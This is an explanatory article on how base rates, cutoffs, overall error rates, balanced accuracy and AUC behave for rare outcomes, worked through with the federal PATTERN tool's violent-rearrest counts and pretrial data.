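# What AUC and error rates mean when the predicted event is rare, with violent rearrest as the main case

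## Risk scores, rare outcomes and the four possible results of a prediction

Recidivism risk assessment estimates, from a person's record, how likely they are to be arrested again. Courts in the United States use it when deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and prisons use it when deciding which prisoners can earn earlier release. Most of the tools simply add up points for things like age and past convictions, and the total is the person's risk score. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), more than one million American defendants are assessed with a pretrial tool each year.

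Some tools predict any new arrest. Others, or separate scales within the same tool, predict a new arrest for violence, which is much less common. About 45% of people released from US federal prisons in fiscal year 2019 had a new arrest or went back into federal custody within three years, while 17% had a new arrest for violence.

Because violent rearrest is rare, the numbers people usually cite in a tool's defense can be misleading. One is the overall error rate, the share of predictions that are wrong. Another is the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank people, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Both can look good even when most people labeled high-risk are never arrested for a violent offense, or when most of those who are arrested for one were not labeled high-risk.

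### From a record to a flag

PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) is the Federal Bureau of Prisons' risk tool. Congress called for such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired three researchers to build it. They used a statistical method called boosted regression on the records of people who left federal prison from fiscal 2009 on to find the combination of items that best predicted new arrests, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). A second team then found coding errors in the data and re-estimated the points. The resulting version, 1.3, has separate scales for general and violent recidivism, with one of each for men and one of each for women.

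Anyone can work out a score by hand. In an invented case on the men's violent scale, a 40-year-old has eight criminal history points (a count that federal sentencing also uses) and a minor act of violence within the past five years. His age adds 12 points to his score, his criminal history 9 and the act of violence 10. A high school diploma takes off 2, and two completed prison programs together take off another 2. If everything else on the form is worth zero, his score is 27.

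The men's violent scale runs from −11 to 71, and the Bureau divides it into four levels: minimum (up to 7), low (8 to 24), medium (25 to 31) and high (32 and above). The man's score of 27 makes him medium risk. On his 41st birthday his age points drop from 12 to 8, which makes him low risk even if nothing else about him has changed. A current conviction for a violent offense would instead add 7 points and make him high risk. The Bureau counts firearms violations as violent for this item, which prisoners have challenged. In 2025 a U.S. District Court denied a petition from a man serving 46 months for illegal gun possession, who argued that the Bureau had wrongly treated his conviction as a crime of violence and so kept him from benefiting from his time credits.

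A cutoff is the score at or above which the user of a tool treats a person as high risk, and a flag is the label that person gets. PATTERN has four risk levels, so there are three possible cutoffs. The most consequential is between low and medium, at 25 points for men and 12 for women on the violent scales. Under the First Step Act, eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of successful participation in programs. Those below this cutoff on both the general and the violent scale, and so at minimum or low risk, earn another five days if their risk has not gone up over two consecutive assessments.

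Being above the line also makes it harder to use credits already earned. In *Federal Prisons* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, explains that medium- and high-risk prisoners must petition the warden to have their credits applied. So a flag can keep a person in prison longer. The violent scale alone rarely puts someone above the line, though. Of the men who left prison in fiscal 2019, 1,597 (4.5%) were above the line on the violent scale but below it on the general one, as were 47 (0.9%) of the women.

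The cutoff between risk levels is a policy decision. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the Attorney General raised the boundary between low and medium on both general scales in April 2022, partly to let more prisoners earn the extra credit and partly to reduce racial disparities. Some prisoners moved from medium to low without any change in their records. Other tools don't use levels for violence. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, converts a violence score of up to seven points into a yes/no flag, with four or more points counting as yes.

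### The PATTERN revalidation and its counts

The First Step Act also requires the Justice Department to check PATTERN every year against what happened to people after their release. These checks include unusually full tables, so they are useful for seeing how the different measures behave. The most recent is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which came out in August 2024 despite its title. The agency planned another review, of people who left prison in fiscal 2020, but in January 2026 GAO still named the August 2024 report as the latest, and the Justice Department does not seem to have published another since. The tool remains in use. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy dated May 7, requires staff to reassess each prisoner's risk at regular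 program reviews.

The 2024 report follows people who left federal prison between October 1, 2018 and September 30, 2019. The researchers excluded anyone with an active detainer (a request from another authority to take custody of them) and anyone known to have died within three years, which left 42,717 people. They then dropped 2,424 more, mostly people who had entered prison before September 2006, because an older classification system had not recorded some of the items that PATTERN needs. The final sample had 35,136 men and 5,157 women.

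None of them had a PATTERN score while in prison, since the Bureau only began using the tool in January 2020. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from old classification records. Nobody in the group left earlier or later because of a PATTERN score, so the tool could not have affected the outcomes it was supposed to predict, which makes the retrospective scoring less of a weakness.

Each person got one score for the first assessment in prison and one for the last. Among men with at least two assessments, the average violent score fell by about 3 points between the first and the last, and nearly half of that drop came from men getting older. The share of all men at medium or high risk on the violent scale fell from 52% to 46%. The counts below use the last assessment, which is the one closest to release, and a follow-up of three years. They are sums of the counts that the report's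 appendix gives separately for five racial and ethnic groups.

| Risk level at last assessment | Men: violent rearrest | Men: no violent rearrest | Women: violent rearrest | Women: no violent rearrest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimum | 83 | 5,373 | 45 | 2,373 |
| Low | 1,403 | 12,259 | 171 | 2,179 |
| Medium | 1,241 | 4,639 | 57 | 276 |
| High | 3,928 | 6,210 | 12 | 44 |
| Total | 6,655 | 28,481 | 285 | 4,872 |

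When the National Institute of Justice calculates error rates from these counts, it treats both the medium and high levels as a positive prediction, or flag. Under this definition, 16,018 men and 389 women have a flag.

### The four possible results

Once there is a single cutoff and a yes/no outcome, every prediction ends in one of four ways. Statisticians call the people who have the outcome positives and the people who do not have it negatives. The words carry no approval: here a "positive" is someone with a new arrest for violence. A true positive is a flagged person who goes on to have such an arrest, and a false positive is a flagged person who does not. A false negative is a person without a flag who has a violent arrest all the same, which makes it a missed case. A true negative has neither the flag nor the arrest. For the men in the PATTERN data, the four cells look like this:

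| | Violent rearrest | No violent rearrest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag (medium or high) | 5,169 true positives | 10,849 false positives | 16,018 |
| No flag (minimum or low) | 1,486 false negatives | 17,632 true negatives | 19,118 |
| Total | 6,655 positives | 28,481 negatives | 35,136 |

This table gives five basic measures, each a fraction. They differ only in which cells go in the numerator and which go in the denominator.

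| Measure | Calculation | Men, three years |
|---|---|---:|
| Base rate (*b* in formulas) | positives ÷ everyone | 6,655 ÷ 35,136 = 18.9% |
| Sensitivity | true positives ÷ positives | 5,169 ÷ 6,655 = 77.7% |
| Miss rate | false negatives ÷ positives | 1,486 ÷ 6,655 = 22.3% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ negatives | 10,849 ÷ 28,481 = 38.1% |
| Overall error rate | (false positives + false negatives) ÷ everyone | 12,335 ÷ 35,136 = 35.1% |

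Sensitivity is also called "recall" or the "true positive rate", and the miss rate is also called the "false negative rate". Sensitivity and the miss rate always add up to 100%, because every positive is either flagged or not. Accuracy is 100% minus the overall error rate, so it is 64.9% for these men.

The false positive rate is the easiest to misread. It is the share of men with no violent rearrest who were flagged, which is 10,849 of 28,481, or 38.1%. It can be mistaken for the share of flags that were wrong, which is 10,849 of 16,018, or 67.7%. The overall error rate counts a missed violent arrest and a mistaken flag as one error each, whatever one thinks of their relative harm.

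All of these measures except the base rate depend on the cutoff. If the Bureau flagged only men at the high level, from 32 points up, the miss rate would rise from 22.3% to 41.0% and the false positive rate would fall from 38.1% to 21.8%, with the same men, scores and arrests. A miss rate or false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the cutoff. The base rate would stay at 18.9% because it describes the men and doesn't depend on the tool.

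### Violent rearrest has no single base rate

The base rate of violent rearrest depends on what counts as violence, how long researchers follow people and whom they follow, so no single figure applies everywhere.

PATTERN's definition is fairly broad, covering any new arrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, weapons or "other violent" offenses. The weapons class presumably includes people caught with an illegal gun who had not hurt or threatened anyone. The published counts combine all six classes, so readers cannot calculate a base rate that excludes weapons offenses.

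Other places count different offenses. New Jersey's courts reported that less than 1% of the people they released before trial in 2018 had a new arrest for the most serious or firearms-related crimes, and 13.8% had one for any indictable offense. Multnomah County, Oregon, uses its own list of violent offenses to score the violence flag of its pretrial tool, according to *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026). All of these definitions count arrests, which are an imperfect record of violence.

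How common violent rearrest appears also depends on the length of follow-up. In the PATTERN data, 7.8% of men had a violent rearrest within one year, 14.0% within two and 18.9% within three. For women the figures were 2.0%, 3.9% and 5.5%. A writer could use the same report to call violent rearrest rare, by citing the one-year figures, or common, by citing the three-year figure for men.

Pretrial studies usually follow each defendant from the day they leave jail until their case closes, so the follow-up period varies from person to person. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study of courts in New Mexico, left out cases that closed less than three days after release, because such a short follow-up would artificially lower the measured rates. For the same reason, a court that takes a year to close a typical case will tend to see more rearrests than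 a court that takes three months, even if their defendants are equally dangerous.

Pollanen gives a range of 2–5% for violent rearrest before trial. That range reasonably describes many places, but rates in local studies vary more widely. *PSA Research*, a collection of summaries from the pretrial reform project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), includes two counties with rates above 5%. The table shows some figures from that collection alongside those for federal prisoners.

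| Group | Follow-up | Base rate of violent rearrest |
|---|---|---:|
| Felony defendants, Cook County, Illinois | until the case ends | about 2% |
| Defendants, Thurston County, Washington | until the case ends | 4.2% |
| Defendants, Lucas County, Ohio | until the case ends | 6%, later 4% |
| Defendants, Fulton County, Georgia | until the case ends | 7% |
| Defendants, Pierce County, Washington | until the case ends | 8.3% |
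| Women leaving federal prison | one year | 2.0% |
| Women leaving federal prison | three years | 5.5% |
| Men leaving federal prison | one year | 7.8% |
| Men leaving federal prison | three years | 18.9% |

Defendants awaiting trial in Pierce County had a slightly higher rate than federal prisoners in their first year after release. One might expect the prisoners' rate to be far higher, but the two rates use different definitions and cover different periods, so it is hard to say whether the result reflects differences between the people or in how the rates were calculated.

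The pretrial rates also leave out everyone who stayed in jail, which was 36% of the people studied in Pierce County and about 40% in Fulton County. If judges hold the more dangerous defendants, as pretrial detention is partly meant to do, the rate among those they release is lower than it would be for all defendants. The rate can also change within one place over a few years. In Lucas County, it fell from 6% to 4% after the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment and changed other pretrial practices.

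A single rate for federal prisoners also combines groups with quite different rates. Among the men in the PATTERN data, the three-year rate ranged from 8.8% for Asian men to 27.5% for Native American men.

There is no agreed rate below which an outcome counts as rare. In the PATTERN data, nearly one man in five was rearrested for violence, which is uncommon at most, while the women's rate of 5.5% is close to the rate in many pretrial courts. Comparing the two groups is useful because they share a definition of violence and a follow-up period. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the base rate, because the women's scale has its own points and cutoff. It flags 7.5% of women, while the men's scale flags 45.6% of men, so any difference in error rates reflects the cutoff as well as the rarity of the outcome.

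The base rate determines how unequal in size the groups with and without a violent rearrest are, which statisticians call class imbalance. For every man with a violent rearrest within three years, there were about four without one. Among women the ratio was 17 to one, and at a pretrial base rate of 2% it would be 49 to one.

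## How a low overall error rate can hide most of the missed cases

PATTERN's violent scale for women missed 216 of the 285 women who had a violent rearrest within three years, or 76%. The men's scale missed 22% of the men who had one. The overall error rates hide this difference and make the women's scale look much better, at 10.4% against 35.1% for the men's. The National Institute of Justice published both miss rates in its 2024 report, and the overall error rates can be calculated from its counts.

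### The error rate as a weighted average

Every wrong prediction is either a missed case or a false positive. A tool can only miss people who are positives, and they make up a share *b* of everyone. It can only wrongly flag people who are negatives, and they make up the rest, 1 − *b*. This gives a simple identity:

overall error rate = *b* × miss rate + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate

So the overall error rate is a weighted average of the other two rates, and the base rate sets the weights. With the PATTERN figures it works out like this:

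| | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 5.5% | 18.9% |
| Miss rate | 75.8% | 22.3% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 38.1% |
| Error from misses | 5.5% × 75.8% = 4.2% | 18.9% × 22.3% = 4.2% |
| Error from false positives | 94.5% × 6.6% = 6.2% | 81.1% × 38.1% = 30.9% |
| Overall error rate | 10.4% | 35.1% |

Misses add 4.2 percentage points to both error rates, even though the women's scale misses more than three times as large a share of the violent rearrests. The women's scale has a lower error rate only because it produces fewer false positives, and it produces few of those because it flags few women.

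As the outcome gets rarer, the miss rate has less effect on the overall error rate. If two tools have the same false positive rate, but one catches every positive and the other catches none, their overall error rates differ by only *b*. Suppose a pretrial tool wrongly flags 5% of negatives in a court where 2% of defendants have a violent rearrest. If it catches all of those defendants, its overall error rate is 4.9%. If it catches none, the rate is 6.9%, and few readers would guess from that figure that the tool had missed every one of them.

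A rare outcome doesn't guarantee a low error rate, though. As *b* shrinks, the overall error rate approaches the false positive rate, which can be high. In the PATTERN data, shortening the follow-up from three years to one lowers the base rate from 18.9% to 7.8%, while the men and their flags stay the same. The overall error rate rises from 35.1% to 40.7% because false positives make up even more of it.

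The other two rates also changed a little in that comparison, with the miss rate rising from 18.9% over one year to 22.3% over three and the false positive rate falling from 42.6% to 38.1%. A flagged man whose first violent arrest comes in his second year out of prison is a false positive at one year and a true positive at three. In a guide to measuring how well violence risk tools perform, Singh (2013) warns that sensitivity and the false positive rate can depend on the base rate in real data, contrary to common belief. The identity holds exactly for any one set of results, but using it to predict results in a place with a different base rate also requires assuming that the miss rate and false positive rate would stay the same.

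The men's and women's scales are different instruments, but the same pattern appears within the men's scale, which applies one set of scoring rules and one cutoff to every man. Among Asian men, the overall error rate was 21.5%, the lowest of the five racial and ethnic groups in the report, but the scale missed a third of the violent rearrests (17 of 51). Among Native American men, more than half of all predictions were wrong, but the scale missed only 10% of the violent rearrests. It put far more of the Native American men above the cutoff, which produced many false positives and few misses.

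### What happens when the cutoff moves

The published counts make it possible to see how the women's scale would have done at other cutoffs.

| Women with a flag | Missed cases | False positives | Miss rate | False positive rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No one | 285 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 5.5% |
| High | 273 | 44 | 95.8% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Medium and high (current) | 216 | 320 | 75.8% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
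| Low, medium and high | 45 | 2,499 | 15.8% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
| Everyone | 0 | 4,872 | 0% | 100% | 94.5% |

If the Bureau also flagged women at low risk, the scale would miss only 16% of the violent rearrests, but nearly half of its predictions would be wrong. The error rate rises and the miss rate falls with each row down the table. Someone who chose the cutoff with the lowest overall error rate would choose the top row, where no one is flagged.

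The women's scale's 76% miss rate depends on the cutoff. At a lower cutoff, the same scores identify 84% of the women who go on to have a violent arrest. The men's scale has a lower miss rate partly because it flags a far larger share of people.

The appropriate cutoff depends on what the flag is for. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) used the records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 states in 1994 to build models for six outcomes, from any new arrest to an arrest for fatal violence. They argue that sentencing, parole and the allocation of social services each need their own balance of sensitivity and false positives, and that overall accuracy may not be the right goal for any of them. Their method lets the user limit one rate and optimize the other, for example by looking for the highest sensitivity with a false positive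 rate of at most 30%. PATTERN's current cutoff for men exceeds that limit. Flagging only high-risk men would meet it but would miss 41% of the violent rearrests.

### Predicting that no one will be rearrested

The top row of the table shows a "tool" that never flags anyone. Its miss rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero, so by the identity its overall error rate is always exactly *b*. That is 5.5% for women and 18.9% for men, in each case about half the error rate of the actual scale. For men, the scale would still have a higher error rate than this at any other cutoff between risk levels. Flagging only high-risk men gives an error rate of 25.4%, and flagging all men above minimum risk gives 66.0%.

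In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test used to classify psychology patients is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than always predicting the more common outcome. A test can fail this standard even if it is valid, in the sense that its scores are related to the outcome. For example, women flagged by the women's scale were about four times as likely to have a violent rearrest as women without a flag, but predicting rearrest for every flagged woman still produces more errors than predicting no rearrest for anyone.

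If no one is flagged, every error is a missed case. Each correct flag removes one error and each mistaken flag adds one, so flagging people reduces the total only if more than half of the flags are correct. For women, there were 69 correct flags (true positives) and 320 mistaken ones (false positives), a net increase of 251 errors over flagging no one. For men, there were 5,169 correct flags and 10,849 mistaken ones, a net increase of 5,680.

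The same condition in terms of rates shows how much harder it gets when the outcome is rare:

sensitivity ÷ false positive rate > (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*

The left side, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a positive than a negative. The right side is the number of negatives for every positive. The women's scale has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 and would need more than 17 to make fewer errors than no tool. The men's scale has a ratio of 2.0 and would need more than 4.3. At a base rate of 2%, a tool would need a ratio above 49.

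Later authors call a test that passes this comparison "clinically efficient". *Dangerous predictions* (Bokhari, 2014), a doctoral thesis, gives three equivalent conditions for this: Meehl and Rosen's original inequality, one that Dawes published in 1962, and a third, easier to compute, that Bokhari named after himself and his supervisor, Lawrence Hubert.

Bokhari (2023) applied the idea to violence in *Clinical (In)Efficiency in the Prediction of Dangerous Behavior*. The article examines clinicians' predictions and the Classification of Violence Risk, a statistical tool developed from a large study of psychiatric patients. Clinicians' predictions were at issue in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, a 1983 Supreme Court case that still governs the use of predictions of future dangerousness in Texas death penalty trials. Bokhari concludes that neither kind of prediction is nearly accurate enough to justify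 routine use.

### Are the two kinds of error equally bad?

Clinical efficiency is open to the obvious objection that it counts a missed violent arrest and a mistaken flag as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. A doctor who orders a second scan for ten healthy patients to find one tumor makes ten errors to avoid one, but most patients would be glad of the extra scans.

This objection is largely right. In the PATTERN counts for women, the current cutoff produces 320 false positives and 69 true positives, or 4.6 mistaken flags for each correct one. Anyone who thinks missing a violent rearrest is at least five times as bad as wrongly flagging someone should therefore prefer using the scale to flagging no one. For men, the ratio is 2.1. A tool can fail the test of clinical efficiency and still be useful, so Bokhari's conclusion about routine use needs a further premise about how much harm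 a mistaken flag does.

That harm varies a lot with how the flag is used. An eligible prisoner flagged by PATTERN can lose five days of credit for every 30 days of programs, while a pretrial flag may contribute to a decision to keep someone in jail who has not been convicted. The same scores, with the same errors, might be acceptable for the first use but not the second.

Psychologists who study hiring have had a related dispute. In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, a reply to Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel, Martin and Terris complained that critics used high false positive rates to argue against valid tests, typically when the behavior was rare. They accepted that this argument has merit in some situations but held that it is generally inappropriate in personnel selection. One reason to treat hiring differently is that an employer with 100 applicants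 for ten jobs has to turn down 90 people regardless, so the useful question is whether the test picks a better ten than the alternative. Prisons and courts mostly don't face this constraint. The Bureau of Prisons doesn't have to put a fixed number of people above the line, so flagging no one is a real option and a fair comparison.

The objection does not help anyone defend a tool by its low overall error rate, because that rate also counts the two kinds of error equally. Counted that way, the women's scale has an error rate of 10.4%, which is worse than the 5.5% from flagging no one. If the two kinds of error should not count equally, the 10.4% doesn't measure anything that matters. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that every cutoff implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, even if no one has stated that judgment.

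### Why a cutoff of 0.5 flags almost nobody

PATTERN gives people points, but many statistical models give each person a predicted probability, such as a 12% chance of a violent rearrest. To turn that probability into a yes or no, software commonly uses a default cutoff of 50% and flags anyone above it. If the probabilities are accurate, this rule minimizes the overall error rate, since flagging people with a 30% chance of rearrest, for example, would be a mistake 70% of the time.

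When the outcome is rare, a model gives very few people a probability of 0.5 or more. If its probabilities are right on average, their mean equals the base rate. With a base rate of 5.5%, at most 11% of people could have a probability of 0.5 or more, and only if everyone else had a probability of zero. Real models don't separate people nearly that well. In the PATTERN data, 38.7% of the men and 21.4% of the women (12 of 56) at the high risk level had a violent rearrest within three years. A rule that flagged only people with a probability of at least 0.5 would flag at most some men with very high scores, and probably no women.

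The National Institute of Justice ran into this problem in its 2021 Recidivism Forecasting Challenge. It gave contestants data on people released from prison in Georgia to parole supervision between 2013 and 2015, and asked them to predict who would reoffend within one, two and three years. The challenge covered recidivism in general, which was much more common than violent recidivism. In most categories, the judges scored forecasts by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which was 1 for a new offense and 0 for none.

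A second set of prizes was for forecasts that were both accurate and fair. The score there was:

(1 − MSE) × (1 − |false positive rate for Black people − false positive rate for white people|)

The rules were meant to penalize models that wrongly flagged one group more often than the other, and they set the cutoff for a flag at 0.5. A model can easily avoid the penalty by keeping every forecast below 0.5, because it then flags no one and both groups have a false positive rate of zero.

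Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, tested this on 18,028 people from the challenge data, 29.8% of whom reoffended in the first year. They fitted several models to half of these people, some using fairly sophisticated methods to equalize the false positive rates. The simple alternative was to take an ordinary model and lower every forecast of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. On the other half of the data, this did as well as or better than the sophisticated methods. The scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.808, and every model had a mean squared error of 0.192 or 0.193.

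Lowering forecasts from above one half to just below it adds little squared error. For a person with a true risk of 55%, lowering the forecast from 0.55 to 0.4999 raises the expected squared error from 0.2475 to 0.25. Few people in the data had forecasts far above one half, so the total error rose only slightly. The scoring formula also had no term for missed cases, so it did not penalize a miss rate of 100%.

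Mohler and Porter entered the contest themselves and used this trick only on their forecasts for women. In the three rounds of the fairness category, they placed first, third and second for women but never reached the top five for men. That isn't a controlled comparison, but another team had a similar experience. Circo and Wheeler (2022), in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, describe their entry, which placed highly on both accuracy and fairness. Wheeler explains in a blog post, *New paper* (2022), that they had essentially biased the results so that no one was high risk, which made the predictions count as "fair".

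Mohler and Porter say such a solution is of no practical use, because the forecasts are meant to identify people who need more support or supervision. The forecasts below 0.5 still contain information, and someone could use them with a lower cutoff. At the official cutoff, though, an entry could identify nobody and still win a prize. The base rate in this case was about 30%. With violent rearrest at 5%, even fewer forecasts would need lowering, and lowering them would reduce accuracy even less.

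### Balanced accuracy and its hidden weights

Balanced accuracy is a common way to keep the base rate from determining how much each group counts. It averages the share of positives whom the tool flagged (sensitivity) and the share of negatives whom it did not flag. Each group gets half the weight, however small it is. A tool that flags no one scores 0% on the first share and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A tool that flags everyone also scores 50%, and one that flags people at random scores about 50%.

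| Who gets a flag | Women: accuracy | Women: balanced accuracy | Men: accuracy | Men: balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No one | 94.5% | 50.0% | 81.1% | 50.0% |
| High | 93.9% | 51.7% | 74.6% | 68.6% |
| Medium and high (current) | 89.6% | 58.8% | 64.9% | 69.8% |
| Low, medium and high | 50.7% | 66.5% | 34.0% | 58.8% |

Balanced accuracy improves on ordinary accuracy as a measure here. At the current cutoff, the women's scale has much higher ordinary accuracy than the men's, but flagging no one would be more accurate than either. The men's scale has higher balanced accuracy, and both scales do better on that measure than flagging no one.

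But averaging the two shares also implies a judgment about how bad each error is. There were about 17 women without a violent rearrest for every woman with one, so missing one of the 285 positives lowers the balanced accuracy as much as wrongly flagging about 17 of the 4,872 negatives. Lowering the cutoff to include the low level would catch 171 more women who went on to have a violent rearrest and wrongly flag another 2,179, or about 13 for each one caught. Because 13 is less than 17, the balanced accuracy for women is higher at the lower cutoff. Someone who thought a missed case was only ten times as bad as a mistaken flag would choose the higher cutoff.

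The 17 is the ratio of negatives to positives among women, not a weight anyone chose, and it changes with the base rate. For men the ratio is 4.3, so balanced accuracy gives a missed violent rearrest about four times as much weight for a woman as for a man. If the same men are followed for one year instead of three, the ratio is 11.8. At a pretrial base rate of 2%, it would be 49. There is no obvious reason for the harm of missing a violent offense to depend on how many other people did not commit one.

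Balanced accuracy also requires a cutoff, and because it is an average, it can hide a poor result for either the positives or the negatives. The women's 58.8% combines a sensitivity of 24% with correct classification of 93% of the negatives. The men's column has the same 58.8% at a cutoff that catches 99% of the positives but wrongly flags 81% of the negatives.

Many researchers stopped choosing a cutoff when comparing models. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, critics in the late 1980s and 1990s objected that accuracy was misleading when one outcome was more common than the other, and that it treated all errors alike. The AUC appealed to them because it summarizes a model's performance across all cutoffs and doesn't require anyone to specify how serious each kind of error is.

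## What AUC measures, and why no error rate can be read from it

PATTERN's violent scale has an AUC of .770 for men and .745 for women over three years, and the National Institute of Justice describes both as strong. The two AUCs are close, but at the current cutoffs the women's scale misses a far larger share of violent rearrests and has a much lower overall error rate. This can happen because the AUC depends on how the scores rank people, while the error rates also depend on where the Bureau sets the cutoffs and how common violent rearrest is.

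### Ranking people in pairs

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a violent rearrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose five men leave prison. Two of them, with scores of 30 and 18, are later arrested for violence. The other three had scores of 25, 18 and 6. Pairing each of the two with each of the other three makes six pairs. The man with 30 outranks all three, which counts as 3. The man with 18 ranks below the 25, ties with the other 18 and outranks the 6, which counts as 0 + .5 + 1, or 1.5. The AUC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or .75.

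In general, with *m* positives and *n* negatives:

AUC = (pairs where the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (*m* × *n*)

The men in the PATTERN data form about 190 million pairs (6,655 × 28,481) of one man with a violent rearrest and one without. An AUC of .770 means that the man with the violent rearrest had the higher score in 77% of these pairs, counting ties as half.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the Bureau doubled everyone's points, every comparison would have the same result. Smithson counts this among AUC's advantages in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out a drawback: halving all of a model's predicted probabilities could make them badly wrong without changing its AUC.

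Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, compares the AUC to a blindfolded clinician drawing from two hats, one with the risk ratings of people who were violent and one with the ratings of people who were not. Prison staff never face that task, because they have one prisoner to assess and don't know which hat his rating belongs in.

Singh also gives an example in which the AUC is perfect but the high-risk cutoff is useless. The Static-99, a tool for predicting new sexual offenses, has scores from 0 to 12, and 6 or more counts as high risk. In the example, 100 men leave custody, and one is later convicted of a new sexual offense. He scored 5, and the other 99 scored from 0 to 4. He scored higher than everyone else, so the AUC is 1. But nobody reached the cutoff, so the miss rate is 100%, while the overall error rate is 1%.

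### The ROC curve and the area under it

The same number is also the area under a curve. To draw the curve, an analyst starts with a cutoff so high that the tool flags no one, then lowers it step by step until the tool flags everyone. Each step adds a point, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The points form the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Random ranking gives a diagonal line with an area of .5 beneath it. If the tool ranks every positive above every negative, the line goes straight up and then straight across, and the area is 1.

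PATTERN's four risk levels give three points between the two ends of the curve.

| Who gets a flag | Men: false positive rate | Men: sensitivity | Women: false positive rate | Women: sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High | 21.8% | 59.0% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Medium and high (current) | 38.1% | 77.7% | 6.6% | 24.2% |
| Low, medium and high | 81.1% | 98.8% | 51.3% | 84.2% |
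| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines divides the area into four strips. Each strip's width is the increase in the false positive rate between its two edges, and its average height is the mean of the sensitivities at those edges. For men, the strips have areas of 0.0643, 0.1113, 0.3797 and 0.1875, which add up to .743. For women, the total is .699.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. The man with the violent rearrest was at a higher risk level than the other man in 61.7% of pairs, and they were at the same level in 25.2%. Adding half of the tied pairs (12.6%) to the 61.7% gives 74.3%.

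Both areas are lower than the published AUCs because grouping the scores into four risk levels loses some of the ranking. For example, a man with 32 points and a man with 71 are both rated "high". Reducing the four levels to a yes-or-no flag loses more of the ranking.

| What is ranked | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full point scores (published AUC) | .770 | .745 |
| Four risk levels | .743 | .699 |
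| Flag or no flag | .698 | .588 |

The bottom row is the same as balanced accuracy, because with only one point between the two ends of the curve, the area under it is (sensitivity + 1 − false positive rate) ÷ 2. The rule on extra time credits uses only the flag, so the published AUC describes a much finer ranking than the one that affects those credits. For women the difference is large, and .588 is not far above the .5 expected from a coin toss.

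### Why the base rate drops out

Suppose there were *k* times as many negatives, with the same mix of scores. This is equivalent to replacing each negative with *k* copies that have the same score. Each original pair becomes *k* pairs with the same result, so the numerator of the AUC formula is *k* times as large. The denominator goes from *m* × *n* to *m* × *kn*, so it is also *k* times as large, and the AUC is unchanged.

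Every point on the ROC curve stays in place too. Sensitivity depends only on the positives, who are the same people as before. The false positive rate is false positives divided by negatives, and both have grown by a factor of *k*.

If there were ten times as many men without a violent rearrest, the base rate in the PATTERN data would fall from 18.9% to 2.3%, which is similar to the rate in some pretrial courts. The AUC would still be .770, the miss rate 22.3% and the false positive rate 38.1%. But the number of men wrongly flagged would rise from 10,849 to 108,490, while the number correctly flagged would stay at 5,169.

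Researchers disagree about whether this invariance is an advantage. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, simulated 156 data sets with different base rates but the same sample size and relationships between variables. Li used 18 measures to evaluate five machine learning models and a random guesser. AUC varied least with the base rate and ranked the models most consistently. Li argues that a measure that changes with the base rate reflects the data as well as the model, so people who use it can't be sure how good the model is.

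Singh, by contrast, worries that a measure unaffected by the base rate leaves out something users need to know, because the usefulness of a violence prediction depends on how common violence is. The two positions are compatible. Li's argument is a good reason for a court to look at the AUC when choosing between two tools for the same defendants. But to know what will happen when it flags people, the court needs the base rate and the cutoff, which the AUC doesn't include.

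### When a different base rate means different people

The proof holds only if the score distribution for positives and the score distribution for negatives each stay the same as the base rate changes. Li's simulation met this condition by design. In practice, base rates usually differ because the people or the outcomes differ, and then the AUC can change too.

A new definition of violence could change the AUC. If the National Institute of Justice stopped counting weapons offenses as violent, men whose only new arrest was for a gun would move from the positives to the negatives. The AUC would fall if those men have scores like the other positives, because the negatives would then include more high scores, and it might rise if their scores are low. The published counts are not enough to check this.

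A longer follow-up also turns some negatives into positives. For the violent scales, this has made little difference to the AUC.

| Scale | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men, violent: base rate | 7.8% | 14.0% | 18.9% |
| Men, violent: AUC | .767 | .766 | .770 |
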